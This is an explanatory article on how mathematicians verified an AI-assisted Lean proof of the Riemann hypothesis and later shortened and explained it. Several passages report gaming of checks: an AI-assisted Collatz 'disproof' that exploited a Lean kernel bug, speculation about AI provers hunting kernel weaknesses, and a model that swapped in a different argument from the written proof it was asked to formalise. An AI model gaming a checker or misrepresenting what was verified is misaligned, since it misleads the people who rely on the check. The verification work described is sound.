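For *s* above 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, which is finite. Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these other zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. There are about 2.2 × 10^18 primes below 10^20, and if Riemann was right, a standard formula for that number is off by less than 2 × 10^10.

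On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release, which had no paper, only a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files. The archive has about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. The web page *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two of the files contain the whole claim. One defines four statements that extend the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that track primes with a given remainder. The other proves these four statements and the hypothesis itself by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files.

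Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained how to judge such a release in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The occasion was OpenAI's release in October of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists Buzzard's four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
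2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the Riemann proof passes on all four counts.

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Only a person can judge whether a formal statement matches the intended one, and for the Riemann hypothesis there is little to read. Alpöge and Claude used a two-line definition that was already in Mathlib. It states that every complex number *s* at which the zeta function is 0 has real part 1/2, unless *s* is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, experts in Lean and in number theory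 had vetted this definition.

It is easy to make small mistakes when stating a theorem. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and all exponents *n* of at least 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but no proof of it will compile.

A mistake that makes a formal statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then compiles. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives essentially this example. Let *n* be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, let *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and conclude that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. No such *n* exists, since every number is itself plus 0. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so *r*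 becomes 1, and Lean accepts a proof about a number that the text doesn't define.

From examples like this they prove that no program can always tell whether such a definition makes sense, not even one that could tell which programs halt. This rules out a perfect automatic translator from mathematical prose into Lean. But this worst-case result doesn't stop anyone from checking a particular definition, such as Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis.

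That check can be a lot of work if Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the list would probably be missing a real simple group, and the theorem would be false. But the proof is no evidence against a mistake that makes the list too long.

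Robin's inequality provides a similar test for Mathlib's zeta function. It is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but involves only whole numbers and their divisors. It states that for every *n* above 5,040, the divisors of *n* add up to less than *e*^γ × *n* × ln(ln *n*), where *e*^γ is about 1.781. The divisors of 5,040 add up to 19,344, just over the bound of about 19,237. For 10,080, the sum is 39,312 and the bound is about 39,878. Maier reports that volunteers combined the Riemann proof with an existing formalisation to get a Lean proof of this inequality, so someone who distrusts the definition of the zeta function can check the definition of a divisor instead.

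Other AI-written formalisations have done much worse on this question. Of about 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture.

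In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated large parts of 26 textbooks into Lean, about 500,000 lines in total. Hales includes this among the year's milestones. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. One examined a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were done, and could not find one without a fatal error. Another found that in algebraic geometry, the system had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. Meta had used AI systems to do most of the checking of whether the Lean statements were faithful to the textbooks.

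### Does the code compile?

Compiling the code sends every proof to the kernel. This needs no judgement but can need a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He refused to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, because Lean code can run commands while it compiles and could in theory delete files.

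Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the Riemann proof on the day of its release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC. Rubinstein got the same result on servers at the University of Waterloo (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of others did too, and they produced identical copies of the exported proof, a file that lists every definition and proof term in full. The file takes up 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 compressed.

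### Does the code prove that statement?

Lean code can compile without proving anything of interest. The placeholder `sorry` stands in for any missing proof and causes only a warning. An author could also declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

An axiom audit catches both tricks. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used in its lemmas, and `sorry` shows up as an extra axiom. Sutherland and Rubinstein both found that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms:

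- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type of object has members, one can pick a member.
- `Quot.sound`: if one groups objects by a relation, related objects count as the same in the result.

An author might instead change a definition, so that a theorem with the right name and wording is about something else. Sutherland ruled out one way of doing this by confirming that all 8,322 Mathlib files in the build matched the official ones byte for byte.

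A tool called Comparator tests for this more generally. Someone who wants a proof writes a challenge file, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The person or AI system with a proof supplies a solution file. According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then takes these steps:

1. It compiles the two files in a sandbox and exports each as plain data.
2. It checks that every definition used in the challenge's statement is the same in the solution.
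3. It checks that the solution uses only permitted axioms.
4. It passes the exported solution to the kernel.

For the Riemann proof, Lean users wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate tool, `con-leche --compare`, confirmed that Alpöge and Claude's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement. The later checks read only exported data, so any malicious code in the 17 million lines could not have interfered with them.

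Comparator can't make up for a badly designed challenge. The documentation describes a challenge that asks a solver to fill in "true" or "false" and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the answer. A solver could instead fill in the Riemann hypothesis and prove in one step that it is equivalent to itself. When a challenge has a blank like this, a person or another program must always check what the solver put there.

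### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

If the kernel has a bug, it may accept a proof of a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that relied on such a bug. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

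De Moura (2026) explains the error in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. For certain definitions of new types, the kernel dropped some parameters before checking them, so it could miss an invalid expression in them. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

Lean users guard against such bugs by running the exported proof through a second, independently written kernel. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. But a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the Collatz disproof. That version had an unrelated bug, and the disproof hid its invalid expression in a form that the bug let through. The bug had already been reported and fixed, and Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Using several kernels therefore protects better against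 accidents than against a prover that searches for weaknesses in all of them.

Two days before de Moura's account appeared, Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, questioned the whole approach, saying he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing huge proof terms for such checkers to towing a spare car that doesn't start either when the first one breaks down. In his own system, Isabelle, the programming language ensures that only the kernel can create theorems, so the proofs need not be stored. De Moura offers some evidence in favor of independent checkers. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But researchers found these bugs by looking for them, so they don't contradict Paulson's point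 about proofs in actual use.

Faults in software outside the kernel can also make a bad proof appear checked. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, presents a nonsensical proof, a few lines long, that Lean displayed as checked. The fault was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, and it affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with version 4.33.1, which is a good reason not to rely on that build alone.

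Some checkers now come with a proof that they are sound. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, supervised Claude as it wrote one called con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a Lean proof that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, each Lean statement corresponds to a set, and each proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one. The soundness proof rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof and also addresses worries about the rules of Lean's logic.

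It does not rule out faults in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore had an AI system translate con-leche into Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The two languages' compilers are unlikely to share the same fault.

These are the results for the Riemann proof, as reported by Sutherland, Maier and the Lean and Mathlib communities:

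| Checker | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | official version | accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | independent, in Rust | accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | modelled closely on the official kernel | accepted all files, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| con-leche | proved sound | accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
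| con-ron | Rust translation of con-leche | accepted the exported proof |

The con-leche and con-ron versions that came with Lean 4.36 could not check the proof because they did not support one type it uses, so Sutherland had to run a newer version of con-leche. Lean's own kernel, which checks an exported file on a single thread, was still running on 22 November. On 25 November, Claude and researchers at Anthropic posted a much shorter proof of the same five statements. Rubinstein ran the full Comparator test on that proof, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it, including a hardened version of Lean's own.

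Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that some people had begun to wonder whether AI systems would exploit kernel bugs to avoid the effort of a real proof. He has not yet seen one do so unless asked to.

### What still has to be trusted

The definitions behind the statement have to be right, and only people can judge whether they are. For the Riemann hypothesis, the definitions come from a well-used part of Mathlib, and Robin's inequality gives a separate test.

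The checkers also have to work, and they are not fully independent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have accepted a faulty soundness proof. Claude wrote con-leche and helped find the Riemann proof. But a false proof would also have had to pass nanoda, which has a different author and no such link to con-leche.

A machine check also depends on axioms. Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, con-leche's soundness proof has to assume that a certain set theory is consistent. The set theory that matches Lean is ZFC plus the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that the usual operations on smaller sets never reach them. Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if this set theory is. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino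 (2026) proved the stronger result that Lean and this set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in that form. The Lean proof therefore shows that this set theory proves the hypothesis, but the list of three axioms does not show whether ZFC alone is enough.

This hardly matters for the truth of the Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis were false, some number would break Robin's inequality, and a finite calculation would prove it. Lean could carry out that calculation, so it would prove both the inequality and its negation. Someone who doubts that inaccessible cardinals exist can therefore still accept the result, as long as they believe that assuming they exist does not lead to a contradiction.

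Finally, users of Comparator must also trust the operating system, the hardware and the sandbox, according to its documentation. A chance fault in one machine is not a serious worry here, because people compiled the proof on many different machines and got the same exported file. Size may become a bigger problem. Sutherland's instructions for repeating the Comparator run call for about 100 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions a Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and admits that the current way of running external kernels will not scale that far.

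### When the written proof is a different proof

Most AI-written formal proofs come with a paper. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean often has not checked the argument in that paper, though readers may assume it has. Their simplest example is the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 the expression is 1, but this product is −1. When they asked the model to write that argument in Lean, it instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but the written one was still wrong.

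An AI system translating a written proof into Lean revises its code, using the proof as a guide, until Lean accepts it. Lean tests only whether the code proves the theorem, so a system that finds a mistake in the written proof can succeed by using a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues' main case is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a smooth outside force can make a solution blow up, reaching infinite speeds in a finite time, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found at least two places where the paper and the Lean proof differ.

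One is Lemma 8.6, which solves an equation involving a periodic function *F* of two variables and limits how sharply the solution can vary. The paper bounds *m* derivatives of the solution using bounds on *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the Lean proof uses *m* + 5. Both proofs split *F* into waves and add up a bound for each wave. For waves with frequency near *r*, the bounds shrink like 1/*r*³ in the paper and 1/*r*⁴ in Lean. The number of such waves grows in proportion to *r*, so the totals behave like the sums of 1/*r*² and 1/*r*³. Both sums are finite, but the faster decay in Lean requires one more derivative of *F*. Since *F* has derivatives of every order, Lean's weaker estimate is enough for the final theorem.

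The other difference is in an estimate that helps show that two solutions must be the same. The Lean version contains an extra quantity, so it does not imply the paper's bound. Its derivation also differs and does not use a published theorem that the paper cites.

These differences are modest, and neither shows a mistake in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the paper is correct. They expect there are more mismatches, but finding them takes slow work on both texts, and they used GPT-6 Astra to help.

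The differences also don't cast any doubt on the theorem, because a formal proof doesn't need to resemble anything else to be valid. If the Lean statement is right and the kernel works, the equations can blow up in the way OpenAI announced, even if every lemma in the paper is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues accept this, and their warning is for people who read or use the paper. For instance, someone who cites its version of Lemma 8.6 relies on a bound that this Lean proof does not establish and that a referee still needs to check.

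The Riemann proof did not have this problem when it appeared. As Torres points out, there was no written proof to compare with the code, so only the statement needed comparing. The Lean check does not cover any account of the argument that people or AI systems write later.

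## Can the long proofs that AI produces be shortened and explained?

Five days after the Riemann proof appeared, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version, made with Claude, that was about 150 times shorter. Explaining the proof is taking longer. By early December 2026, a 265-page guide still left the argument's central estimate unproved.

### Why short proofs are hard to find

The problem in Gödel's 1956 letter, deciding whether a formula has a proof of *n* symbols, is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The reason is that any list of clauses can be turned into the statement "some assignment satisfies all of these". If such an assignment exists, writing it down and checking each clause gives a short proof. If none exists, the statement is false, so a sound theory cannot prove it. A fast way to tell whether a short proof exists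 would therefore quickly solve every problem that SAT solvers work on.

In 2001 Michael Alekhnovich, Samuel Buss, Shlomo Moran and Toniann Pitassi proved that it is NP-hard even to estimate the length of the shortest propositional proof to within any constant factor. Unless P = NP, no fast program can always get within a factor of 100 of the true length, for example. This holds for resolution, Frege systems and most other standard proof systems.

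Their argument uses theorems that follow from many different combinations of lemmas. Here is a simplified example. Suppose a theorem needs six facts, and each of these lemmas takes 1,000 steps to prove:

| Lemma | Facts it supplies |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| D | 3 |
| E | 6 |

A proof that uses lemmas C, D and E takes about 3,000 steps. We can't delete any of them, because each supplies a fact that the others don't. But a proof that uses lemmas A and B takes only 2,000 steps. With thousands of lemmas, finding the smallest sufficient combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one close to the smallest.

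One might still hope for a program that finds some proof whenever a short one exists, even if its own proof is considerably longer. In 2019 Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller ruled this out for resolution, unless P = NP. They showed that no program can always find a resolution proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. Their argument, leaving out some technical adjustments, goes as follows:

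1. Take any list of clauses *F*. We want to know whether some assignment satisfies it.
2. Write a second list *G*, which states that *F* has a resolution proof of contradiction with at most *s* lines, where *s* is a suitable power of the size of *F*.
3. If some assignment satisfies *F*, then *G* is false, and resolution can show this briefly. Every line of the supposed proof would have to be true under that assignment, but the last line is the empty clause, which is never true.
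4. If no assignment satisfies *F*, resolution has no short proof that *G* is contradictory. Atserias and Müller showed that any such proof is exponentially long. This is the difficult part.
5. Run the proof-finding program on *G* for a polynomial number of steps. It succeeds exactly when some assignment satisfies *F*, so it would solve a problem that is NP-hard.

For stronger systems, the evidence comes from cryptography. Maria Luisa Bonet, Toniann Pitassi and Ran Raz showed in 2000 that a similar program for Frege systems would give a fast way to factor certain large numbers.

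Someone may still be able to shorten a particular proof despite these results. They imply that every fast method must fail on some formulas, but those formulas may look nothing like the ones mathematicians care about. The same kind of obstacle applies to SAT solvers, which still settle many formulas with millions of clauses. Shortening an AI-written proof is also easier than the task in these theorems, because it starts from a correct proof and the shorter one can still be far from the shortest possible. If the first proof is very wasteful, a large reduction may be easy.

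The results do make it hard to know when to stop shortening a proof. When nobody can shorten it further, it may be close to the shortest possible, or the next improvement may require replacing several parts at once, as in the example with lemmas A to E.

### Tools that shorten proofs

The simplest tools shorten a proof only by deleting steps it doesn't need. DRAT-trim, a checker for SAT proofs, works backwards from the final contradiction and can discard every clause that the contradiction doesn't depend on.

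Language models can also rewrite. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a model to simplify Lean proofs without giving it any human examples of simplification. The model proposes a shorter version, Lean checks that it still proves the theorem, and the successful attempts become training material. In use, the model works in rounds and tries to shorten its own best result again. It achieved these reductions on proofs that other AI systems had written:

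| Proofs | Reduction in length |
|---|---|
| miniF2F, mostly school competition problems | 87% |
| PutnamBench, university competition problems | 57% |
| Seed-Prover's proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 49% |

The reductions are smaller for harder problems. But some AI systems pad their proofs more than others, so the figures may partly reflect how much padding each original contained.

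A Lean script can be shorter simply because it leaves more of the work to an automatic tactic, as the earlier examples with `omega` and `ring` showed. Gu and colleagues found that their simplified proofs tend to check faster, which suggests that the model removed some of the work instead of only shifting it to tactics. The simplified proofs were also better training data for systems that write proofs, so developers have a reason to shorten proofs even if nobody reads them. Slides from Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that develops Lean, also link compact proofs to better training data and better AI provers.

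A proof can be shortened without becoming readable. ImProver, a 2024 system by Riyaz Ahuja, Jeremy Avigad and colleagues, treats length and readability as separate goals, and the user has to choose which one the language model optimizes for.

### Shortening the Riemann proof

Volunteers found little they could simply delete from Alpöge's proof, though he had guessed that most of it was unnecessary. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes a project called rh-trim that tried to remove everything the final theorems never use. This would have shortened the proof by at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The project also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for it, and much of that is established mathematics that Mathlib did not yet contain.

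A wider effort by the Lean community got further. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye 2026) reports that volunteers had removed about a fifth of the lines by 26 November. But by then Sernau's team had published a complete rewrite in two editions. The compact edition is meant to use as little code as possible, while the readable one has a clearer structure, more documentation and a guide for readers.

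Published figures for the size of the proof differ partly because some count every line and others leave out comments and blank lines:

| Version | All lines | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | about 17.5 million | about 15 million |
| After volunteers' trimming, 26 November | about 13.7 million | not given |
| Readable edition, 25 November | about 478,000 | about 300,000 |
| Compact edition, 25 November | about 113,000 | about 76,000 |

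Sernau's 15 million is a round figure for the original, and it presumably counts only code, like the 76,000 he compared it with. By that comparison, the compact edition is about 200 times shorter than the original. Counting all lines, it is about 150 times shorter. Jay's figure of a 99.56% cut mixes the two counts by comparing 76,000 lines of code with 17.4 million lines of all kinds. Dehaye describes the readable edition as 29 times shorter than the trimmed version, which makes it about 37 times shorter than the original.

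Sernau revealed only part of the method. The team replaced definitions with their full contents, which turned the proof into one long, flat argument. They looked for simplifications and then packed the result into definitions again. Nested definitions and lemmas normally keep a proof short, but they can also hide duplication between distant parts. In the flat version, the team could simplify across the boundaries between files. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. For example, the rewritten proof avoids a part of the original connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a statement about number systems built from roots of 1. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and Sernau and his colleagues gave direction and advice.

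Besides running the Comparator test described in the previous section, Rubinstein compiled all 794 modules of the compact edition and confirmed that its theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran Comparator without its sandbox because his computing cluster does not allow it, but Andrew Sutherland ran the test with the sandbox and got the same result.

The rewritten proof is also much easier to check at home. According to Jay, the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server. The new version takes one or two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already compiled.

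The argument's length on paper is less clear. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages, but this relies on Alpöge's joke figure of 250,000 pages for the original. Landymore's figure of 60,000 pages would reduce the estimate to about 310. Landymore does not explain where the 60,000 comes from, but it is plausible because it implies about 245 lines of code per page, close to the 270 lines of Isabelle that Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson needed for a one-page proof.

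Even so, 310 pages is probably too low, because code written to be as short as possible likely packs more mathematics into each line than the original did. But a paper for specialists could cite much of the established mathematics that the Lean proof has to build from scratch.

Progress then slowed. The Lean community adopted the readable edition in place of the original, and volunteers merged more than 2,000 further changes into it. By 27 November the edition had grown slightly, to 480,238 lines, and the number of definitions and lemmas that the final theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks small changes no longer help and only a larger change in the argument would. He is not a neutral judge, because he had been working on a rival, shorter reading of the proof, but the slowdown is what one would expect if shortening the proof further requires replacing several parts at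 once.

A shorter proof may already be possible. Jay quotes an online commenter who had used a $100 ChatGPT plan to rebuild about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines before Sernau's team published theirs. At that rate, the whole proof would take about 50,000 lines, though the remaining 30% could be the hardest part.

### Explaining it

The two editions show that shortening a proof and explaining it can be very different goals. The readable edition is more than four times as long as the compact one, and its roughly 177,000 comment and blank lines take up more space than the whole compact edition. When Jay's article appeared on 26 November, no mathematician had read either edition in full, and neither came with a paper.

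A proof can also omit something that the theorem doesn't need but a reader wants to know. Dehaye points out that one step of the new proof uses a positive number without calculating it. The theorem only requires the number to be positive, but Dehaye wants to know its value because he thinks it matters for understanding the argument.

Several people have instead tried to explain the overall structure. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components, and the main idea concerns a weighted count of primes. For a number *y*, the count adds ln *p* × (*y*/*n* − 1) for every power *n* of a prime *p* up to *y*. The total is close to *y* ln *y* − 1.577*y*, which for *y* = 1,000,000 is about 12,238,295. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the real total differs from this by less than 50, and in general the difference grows at most in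 proportion to √*y*. A zero of the zeta function with real part 0.6 would make the difference grow roughly like *y*^0.6.

The proof then has three stages:

1. **Arithmetic.** It combines many differences of this kind, for the zeta function and its relatives, and shows that the combination stays below a limit that grows only slightly faster than √*x*. The limit holds for every *x* between some *Y* and *Y*^(3/2), and *Y* can be as large as we like.
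2. **Analysis.** A zero with real part above 1/2 would eventually break this limit, so there is no such zero.
3. **Reflection.** The zeros that matter come in pairs, placed symmetrically on either side of 1/2. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, so there are none on the left either.

The second and third stages use well-understood methods. The map comes with separate Lean theorems that make these deductions by assuming the first stage, and Lean's kernel accepted them. Almost all the difficulty is therefore in the first stage. It uses chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. A chain has about √*x* links, or about 1,000 when *x* is a million. The map shows where the proof uses these lifts, but a reader still has to read the Lean code to see why the limit holds.

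Rubinstein's guide covers more of the detail and stops at a similar point. He wrote it with Claude and two other AI tools, in the style of classical number theory and for the zeta function alone. The first version, on 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it derives from published theorems, and a main inequality, which gives an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces this inequality to thirteen hypotheses, stated in classical terms, and proves none of them outright, though it works through the simplest case in full.

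A reader of the guide can therefore learn why the main inequality implies the Riemann hypothesis, but not yet why the inequality is true. The missing proofs don't make the theorem less certain, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the guide. To complete the guide, someone still has to prove the thirteen hypotheses on paper or show that each one matches something the Lean code proves. This matching takes careful work, as the mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues found in the Navier–Stokes paper show.

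Other maps are automatic and much rougher. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the treemap of the original files, uses a program to guess which area of mathematics each file belongs to. The guess matches a language model's reading of the file only about half the time. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares five Lean proofs by dividing mathematics into 35 fields. The Riemann proof draws on 12 fields, more than any of the other four proofs. In the Riemann proof, 29% of the links between steps cross from one field to another. Zador sorted the files based on their names and the names of the results inside them. He is a neuroscientist and warns readers that he is not a mathematician.

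If these figures are even roughly right, the proof's breadth will make it hard to understand however short it becomes. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A compact proof that assumes all of that knowledge would be clear only to the few readers who have it.

### Digesting a proof

Terence Tao and others call the work of turning a correct proof into one that people understand and can reuse "digestion". On 20 November, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new AI-assisted results in order of how digested they were:

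| Result | State on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Blowup for the Euler equations, with no outside force | human-readable paper and a Lean proof |
| Blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations, with no outside force | technically readable paper that still needs proper writing, and a Lean proof |
| Riemann hypothesis and its extension to Dirichlet L-functions | Lean proof only |

All three have Lean proofs, so the order does not reflect how certain they are. Tao could already describe the strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof, which experts had expected might work. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. He expected the Riemann proof to take some time to digest, though he thought it would help that mathematicians could ask Alpöge questions.

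People can digest a proof much more quickly when it is short. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn several complex numbers into equally many others. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches small regions near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, then near any given point we can recover the inputs from the outputs. The conjecture was that another polynomial map then recovers the inputs everywhere. On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

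Baez (2026) gives the formula. It turns *x*, *y* and *z* into three numbers, which we can call *a*, *b* and *c*:

- *a* = *y*²(3*xy* + 4)(*xy* + 1) + *z*(*xy* + 1)³
- *b* = 3*xy*²(3*xy* + 4) + 3*xz*(*xy* + 1)² + *y*
- *c* = 2*x* − *x*³*z* − 3*x*²*y*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine which point it came from. Anyone who can differentiate polynomials can check this by hand, and Ramos and colleagues checked it in Isabelle on the day of the announcement. The proof is short, but it doesn't show where the formula comes from or why it works.

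The next day, Tao's blog published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Much of the mystery disappears after one substitution. Let *q* = *x*/(1 + *xy*). Multiplying everything out shows that

2*aq*³ − *bq*² + 2*q* − *c* = 0.

So if we know the outputs *a*, *b* and *c*, we can look for the inputs by solving a cubic equation for *q*, which can have three solutions. For the output (−1/4, 0, 0), the equation is −*q*³/2 + 2*q* = 0. Its solutions 0, −2 and 2 give the three points above, in that order.

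The same equation explains why the map can be undone near every point. The slope of the cubic at *q* is 6*aq*² − 2*bq* + 2, which equals 2/(1 + *xy*) and so is never 0. Therefore *q* is never a repeated solution, and a small change in *a*, *b* and *c* moves it only slightly, so we can follow it and recover *x*, *y* and *z*. (Points with *xy* = −1 need separate treatment, with *q* counted as infinite, but the conclusion is the same.) So the determinant is never 0, and since it is a polynomial in complex variables, it must be constant.

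This explanation is longer than the bare check, which needs only one determinant and three substitutions, but it replaces a formula that looks arbitrary with a familiar fact about cubics. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, show that a few simple properties account for which powers of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the formula, but they say that explaining the coefficients is an open problem. The cubic helps a little with this, since changing any one coefficient would break the equation, but it doesn't explain how anyone would have thought of the formula.

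The Riemann proof can't be made understandable with one substitution, but the proof of a weaker result is more encouraging. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says only that all the zeros of the zeta function have real parts below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Riemann hypothesis* reports that AI proved it before the full hypothesis, and that human experts had unpacked the proof by 19 October.

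In early December, the full proof was still at an earlier stage, with a readable Lean edition of about 480,000 lines, several maps and Rubinstein's unfinished guide. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson predicted on the day of the release that distilling the proof's ideas would take years. But specialists had begun to explain it in person. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on it at Cambridge, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the theatre.

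## Can a proof be checked without being read in full?

The independent kernel nanoda read a 61.6-gigabyte file to check the Riemann proof. In principle, a program could read only a few random bits of a formal proof and still detect a false theorem with high probability, provided someone first rewrote the proof in a suitable code. This kind of check can assure people that a theorem is true, but it doesn't help them understand why.

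### Transparent proofs

Random checks of an ordinary formal proof don't work well. If a proof has a million steps and one is wrong, a program that checks 1,000 random steps misses the error 99.9% of the time. For random checks to work, the proof has to be rewritten so that any error spreads over much of the file.

Polynomials can encode data so that any change to it alters most of the encoding. To encode two numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to 100, list the values of the line *aX* + *b* at *X* = 0, 1, 2, …, 100, keeping only the remainders on division by 101. Because 101 is prime, two different lines agree at no more than one of these points. Changing *a* or *b* therefore changes at least 100 of the 101 entries, and checking one entry at random reveals the change at least 99% of the time. Real constructions use polynomials in many variables and also need a way to test that the encoded file contains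 the values of a polynomial.

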